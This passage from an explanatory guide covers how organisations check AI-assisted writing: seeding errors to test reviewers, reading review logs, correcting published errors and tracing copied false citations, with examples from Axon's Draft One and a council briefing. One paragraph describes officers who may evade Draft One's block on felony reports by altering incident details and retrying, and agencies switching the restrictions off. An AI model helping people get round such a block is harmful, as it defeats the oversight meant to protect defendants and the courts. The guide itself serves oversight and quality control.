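### Objections to seeded errors

Reviewers may resent colleagues planting errors to test them, especially if managers use the results to discipline people. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that most police agencies said they would not use the planted sentences. An organisation can reduce the resentment by announcing the tests in advance, showing reviewers what they missed and reporting only team results. Announcing the tests need not make them ineffective. The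 airport screeners knew they were being monitored, and their scores still predicted how well they caught real items.

A more serious risk is that a seeded error reaches readers, so that the organisation publishes a falsehood it wrote itself. Somebody other than the reviewer should keep a list of the exact wording, and a program should block release while any of it remains, as Draft One does. The program could still miss a planted sentence that was reworded during editing. It is safer to plant errors in a duplicate, copy the reviewer's corrections of real errors into the clean original, and release the original. For court filings and messages to patients, where a mix-up could do serious harm, it is better to use old documents.

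Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average detection rate rose over four years. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the pictures. As more screeners approached a perfect score, their scores became harder to tell apart, and the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures once the average detection rate approaches 90%.

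The best errors to seed in documents are probably real mistakes from earlier drafts, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The number of seeded errors should vary, and some test documents should contain none, so that reviewers do not stop looking once they have found the usual number. Buser and colleagues describe a similar danger at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no planted threat.

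### Warning signs in the logs

Logs cover every document and take no reviewer time, but they record what people did and not whether they were right.

| Sign | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost everything | They approve by reflex | The drafts may be good. If 2% of citations are false, a perfect reviewer approves 98% |
| Approvals come too quickly for anyone to have opened the source | Nobody read it | The reviewer may have read several sources first and entered the verdicts together |
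| People often override halts | They see halts as an obstacle | The checker may raise many false alarms. Somebody who overrode every flag from the cascade would be right about two times in three |
| People switch off checks near deadlines | They are giving up accuracy for speed | A database may have failed, and most documents reach their final checks near a deadline anyway |

If a reviewer approves 40 claims in six minutes, each gets an average of nine seconds, which is too short to find a passage in a report. But a reviewer can also leave a source open for ten minutes without reading it. A log with no warning signs may only mean that people do the awkward parts of their work outside the logged system, as the Texas lawyer did when he pasted his brief into ChatGPT.

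Such signs can be ambiguous, as in Draft One's current logs. By default, the software blocks draft reports on felonies or arrests. If a blocked officer changes the incident details and tries again, the log records both attempts, but the officer may be evading the rule or correcting a mistake. The log also records any change to the settings, which a department may have made as a matter of policy. Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions".

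Counting edits has similar problems. Departments can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft before they submit it. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement by rearranging sentences. An officer whose draft is already accurate still has to change it.

Warning signs are best used to decide what to check. If one reviewer approves claims unusually quickly, for example, the organisation can audit a sample of the documents that person reviewed before drawing any conclusion.

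### When an error reaches readers

Suppose the council releases its briefing and a teacher points out that the breakfast trial measured attendance, not exam results. The council must first decide whether to withdraw the briefing or correct it. It can apply Topaz's test for journal articles, which is to withdraw the document if its conclusions depend on the false claim and otherwise correct it. The council should also withdraw the briefing temporarily if councillors might vote before anyone can finish checking it.

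A correction should name the passages that changed. The council could write:

> Correction, 4 March. Page 3 stated that free breakfasts raised exam results. The trial it cited measured attendance, not exam results. The council has rewritten that sentence and deleted the forecast on page 5, which relied on the same claim.

A reader who has already used page 5 can see at once that it is no longer valid. A notice that the council has "updated some references" would not help that reader, and silently replacing the file would be worse. If the false material is a quotation, the notice should also state plainly that the person never said it, as in the Ars Technica case.

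Someone then has to recheck the rest of the briefing, followed by other documents from the same people and tools in the same period. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, corrected several other filings besides its emergency motion. It makes sense to start with the documents most likely to be wrong or to cause harm, then take a random sample of the others to estimate how widespread the problem is.

An organisation can measure whether review works and correct released errors only if it can find the documents AI helped write. When EFF asked police departments for reports written with Axon's Draft One, the department in Lafayette, Indiana, said it could not list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a standard sentence about AI in every such report, and by searching for that sentence it found more than 3,000 reports from a period of about four months. Axon's 2026 guide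 describes a department-wide usage report and an option to keep the AI's original drafts, which is off by default.

The council also has to trace who relied on the error. It can search its own files for the trial's title and the sentence about exam results, and write directly to everyone who received the briefing, since few will return to the web page and see the notice. Tracing matters most when somebody has already acted on the error. Fradella and White note that nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and that the police report is often the main account of what happened. If a department finds a false statement in a report after the defendant has pleaded guilty, correcting its own file achieves little unless the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also hear about it.

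Finally, the organisation should change the step that failed. Concluding that the reviewer should have been more careful does not identify that step. If nobody compared what the trial measured with what the briefing claimed, the council could require a written comparison of this kind for every claim behind a main conclusion. A few months later, it can test whether the change worked by planting the same kind of error in another draft and checking whether the reviewers catch it.

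### How false citations spread

A false citation is much harder to correct once other people have copied it. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper on AugMix, a machine-learning method, in 16 conference papers. The paper exists, but the copied title mentions "data shift", which the real title does not. The researchers found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, returned the wrong title and may have been the source. Authors who used the button would have had little reason to doubt the title.

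An entirely invented reference can spread in the same way. Somebody publishes it, search engines index the reference list, and other authors copy the entry without looking for the work. Each copy makes the reference look more credible. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents mostly took their references from Google Scholar's "cite" button and 4.8% copied them from other papers.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not routinely check reference lists. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Language models trained on papers containing these references may reproduce them for new authors.

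Copying also weakens automatic checks. Zhao and colleagues treated a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. This test accommodates the many genuine older works that have no record of their own, but an invented reference would also pass once enough authors had copied it. A drafting workflow is safer if it counts a source as found only when the search leads to the work itself or to a publisher's or library's record of it. An organisation that discovers a fabricated reference in its own publication should also search for the title, and tell the databases that list it and the authors who have repeated it.
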